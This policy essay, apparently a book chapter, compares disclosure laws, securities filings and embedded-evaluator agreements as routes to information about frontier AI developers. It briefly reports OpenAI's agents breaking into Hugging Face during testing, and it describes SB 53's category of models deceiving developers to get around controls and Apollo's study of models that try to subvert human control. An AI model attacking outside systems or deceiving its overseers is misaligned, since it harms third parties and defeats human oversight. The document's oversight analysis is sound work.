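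With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. If testers found that a model gave real help with making a pathogen, the public should learn something about it by the day of release. Delaware stockholders have no right to that much information so early. But the company writes the summary and may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years, so an investigator could later ask for it.

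### What only the state sees

Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services information that stays confidential, including a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules before passing it.

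Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public cannot get the reports through a records request. Starting in 2027, the office will publish an anonymized yearly summary.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and according to the Assembly analysis, lawmakers limited some categories to incidents that do harm. No injuries have been reported from the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The attack might still qualify under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers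 could dispute nearly every one of those points. The title page of California's suit over the break-in does not cite SB 53.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic takes in every 12 minutes. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. A company may care more about the lawsuit than the fine, because a court case over a missing incident report would be bad publicity and could lead to discovery. The penalties also apply to a company that breaks its own published framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

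SB 53 protects employees who disclose internal information if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger or has broken the law. The protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to newspapers or private evaluators, so it would probably not have helped the three safety employees whom OpenAI reportedly fired. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill's protections.

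Each large developer must have an anonymous internal channel for such reports, and must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. A director accused in a report does not receive it. This requirement puts certain warnings in front of the board whether or not managers want them there, which the PBC statute does not do.

### New York's law and the EU's

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity," according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed amendments on 27 March 2026. MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

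New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents sooner, within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general enforces the law, and IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that private individuals cannot sue under it.

The bigger difference between the New York and California laws may be who administers them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office inside the Department of Financial Services that can make rules, so New York could ask for more information later without passing another statute. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power to add to what developers must report.

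The EU AI Act gives officials much stronger powers. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand documents and information from a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a serious EU-wide risk. It can ask for access through an API or by other means, including source code. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

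A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum fine for one violation.

Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay. The public receives much less, mainly a summary of the training content, because officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Act is weaker than SB 53 on models that a company never offers to customers, since its duties generally begin when a model reaches the European market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so California's rules on internal use fit that case better.

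### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's aim of a "minimally burdensome national standard." An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the agencies would have to persuade a court.

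Congress could override state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill to do this on 4 June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the draft would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours.

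As that draft shows, an override of state law would not necessarily reduce access. An auditor who examined a developer every six months might learn more than California learns from summaries. But the states would have lost their own rules first, and whether the exchange was worthwhile would have depended on what the auditors could see and publish.

Congress does not appear to have passed a statute overriding these laws by early December 2026. The privacy group EPIC was still opposing the idea in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

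### What a stock market filing reveals

A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that describes its business, main risks, finances, executives' pay and largest stockholders, and attaches its important contracts. Anyone can read the statement online. The company can have the SEC review a draft in private, but must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Once the shares are listed, the company must also file annual and quarterly reports.

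Anthropic's filing disclosed how much the company had committed to spend on computing. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion in cash. As a private company, Anthropic had not had to publish accounts showing this. Bills that large make it harder to hold a model back. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as describing a business plan that depends on "closing the loop," or using AI to build better AI, and as showing that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

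Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out a material fact that the rules require. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Because this standard protects investors rather than the public, a test result that revealed a danger could be immaterial if the harm would fall on other people and the company seemed unlikely to pay for it.

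A company's duty to disclose information is narrower after the offering. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can use the main antifraud rule to sue over half-truths, but not over pure silence. Listed companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but this rule concerns attacks on the company's own systems and data. An AI agent that escaped and damaged someone else's computers would not clearly trigger it.

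Early filings can leave out a lot of information. Anthropic's October version left the price and number of shares blank and warned that the information was incomplete, as is normal at that stage. It also omitted third-quarter results. Some people accused Anthropic of hiding them, but Mowshowitz thought 26 days was too short to prepare full statements to the required standard and expected them in an amendment.

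Companies can also redact contract terms that are not material and that they treat as private, as Anthropic did with the revenue targets in its Google agreement. The SEC can question a redaction, but it does not certify that a prospectus is accurate, and the prospectus must include a notice to that effect.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

SB 53 makes developers explain how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to give any of them access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators access anyway. He compared this to bank supervision, in which government examiners sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

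On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive material but cannot veto publication.

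Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, covers four organizations, each with a narrower task.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; restricted contact with employees |
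| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |

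Embedded pilots give outside evaluators considerable access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will study training, testing and internal use. In Transluce's pilot with OpenAI, Transluce staff will be able to read models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

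Critics wanted evaluators to be able to find information they hadn't known to ask for. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complains that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could deter the employees with the most to report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

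OpenAI's publication rules are also tighter than Anthropic's. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. OpenAI had also wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding about the company's judgment.

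Transluce's ban on results from internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction, because outsiders know least about unreleased models and the Hugging Face attack happened during testing.

OpenAI's arrangements are pilots that will lapse unless the parties extend them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Anthropic described the access it provides as ongoing, but SE Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had at will. This weakens the comparison with banks, which cannot dismiss their examiners. SE Gyges also doubted METR's independence, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

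A company that ended a voluntary access agreement early would attract attention, and it might face a consumer protection claim if it had advertised the access to customers, but neither consequence protects access as reliably as a statute.

### What METR saw and could not publish

From August to October 2026, METR used this kind of access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen interviews with employees and examined data on computing, headcount and test scores. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

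In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

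METR could also compare the public and private versions of a company report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a report that Anthropic published in August and also gave to METR in a private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and it included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

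METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold. The public wording left out the doubt a careful reader would most have wanted to know about, although it was not false. Stockholders had no realistic way to discover the omission, and an official would have needed to suspect a discrepancy before asking for the private version.

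Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the public needs the evidence as well as the evaluators' verdict. An accountant can certify a company's books because accounting has settled methods, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might seize control. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which supports her argument. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence, so outsiders have more reason to worry when it is kept secret.

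### The trade-secret objection

AI developers have a reasonable argument against publishing everything. A trade secret is valuable because competitors do not know it, and publication permanently destroys that value. xAI made this argument when it sued on 29 December 2025 to block a California law, separate from SB 53, that requires companies to disclose information about the data they use to train generative AI (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are valuable because they are not public.

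The argument has some support in constitutional law. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised to protect. A rival could also use a list of datasets to decide what to buy or copy.

In answer to xAI, California points to the wording of the law, which asks for a "high-level summary" of the datasets, not the data themselves. A company can describe its sources in general terms without disclosing the selection and cleaning methods that make them useful. The law took effect in January 2026, and in March a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued. That ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and xAI would have a better case against a state that demanded much more detail.

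Concern about helping competitors is a strong reason not to publish training methods, but a much weaker reason not to show them to someone who must keep them secret. SB 53 and the EU AI Act both rely on this distinction by giving officials sensitive material and the public a limited version. The concern does not justify withholding facts that have no competitive value, such as how often managers overruled the safety staff. The difficult cases involve figures that matter to both rivals and the public, such as the speed of Anthropic's research.

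Developers are also tempted to call embarrassing information a trade secret. METR's right to announce that Anthropic had made redactions is a useful check, because it lets readers judge how much to discount the published report. SB 53 provides a similar check by requiring companies to describe each redaction, but neither measure lets outsiders test whether the redacted information was really a trade secret.

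### Where corporate structure still matters

AI statutes define the companies they cover by what those companies do. SB 53 applies to the "person" that trained a model, and it counts affiliates' revenue so that a developer cannot avoid its requirements by moving training to a small subsidiary. At OpenAI, the duties therefore fall on the company, not the Foundation, which trains no models. Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board should see the quarterly whistleblower reports. Zico Kolter should also receive them, because he has a right to that board's papers.

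Securities law binds the company that sells the shares. Anthropic registered its own stock, and its filing had to cover the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the share classes because they affect who controls the company. If OpenAI Group lists its shares, it will have to explain the Foundation's control for the same reason, though the Foundation itself would not be listed.

Corporate structure matters more for voluntary access, because a board can widen it, narrow it or let it lapse. OpenAI's nonprofit parent makes a difference because its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive Transluce's complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public report. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. At Anthropic, the directors whom the Trust elects could insist that METR stay, but they would have to persuade or outvote their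 colleagues.

PBC status may make directors slightly more willing to accept the costs of outside access. If evaluators' findings delayed a profitable model, PBC directors could defend the access as good for the public, without having to show that it would eventually benefit stockholders. But directors of an ordinary corporation can usually argue that it would, because outside scrutiny can reassure customers, prevent an expensive disaster and discourage harsher regulation.

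Companies' conduct suggests that legal form matters little. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise in which four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, are PBCs, while Google and Meta are ordinary corporations. Only the two PBCs agreed to embedded evaluators later that year, but this may be because both had had serious public incidents or made public promises that were hard to drop.

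The balancing requirement also does not always favor openness. Anthropic could argue that its redactions protect both its investors and humanity, by preventing a faster AI race, and a court would be unlikely to scrutinize either reason.

The table compares the routes by the four kinds of access. A dash means that a route does not ordinarily give that kind of access.

| Route and what it depends on | Company-written report | Inspecting records | Compelling documents | Working inside |
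|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit statement (PBC status) | Stockholders, at least every two years | — | — | — |
| Charter filing (state corporation law) | — | Anyone who requests a copy | — | — |
| Stockholder inspection (state corporation law) | — | Stockholders with a proper purpose | A court can enforce the demand | — |
| Lawsuit (any valid legal claim) | — | — | The parties, through discovery | — |
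| OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee (nonprofit control and the 2025 agreements) | — | The committee's chair sees board papers | — | The Foundation can draw on staff, research and models |
| Anthropic's Trust (charter and trust agreement) | Trustees, through notices and reports | Directors whom the Trust elects | — | — |
| Attorneys general's 2025 terms (nonprofit parent) | The public yearly; officials in regular meetings | — | Officials, for certain major changes | — |
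| Investigative subpoena (mostly consumer law) | — | — | Attorneys general and the FTC | — |
| SB 53 (AI law) | The public, and California officials in confidence | — | — | — |
| RAISE Act (AI law, from 1 January 2027) | The public and New York officials | — | — | — |
| EU AI Act (AI law) | The public and the Commission | — | The Commission | Appointed experts can test models but do not join the staff |
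| Securities filings (a public share offering) | Anyone | Anyone can read filed contracts, with redactions | — | — |
| Embedded evaluators (agreement with the company) | — | The chosen evaluators, within agreed limits | — | The chosen evaluators |
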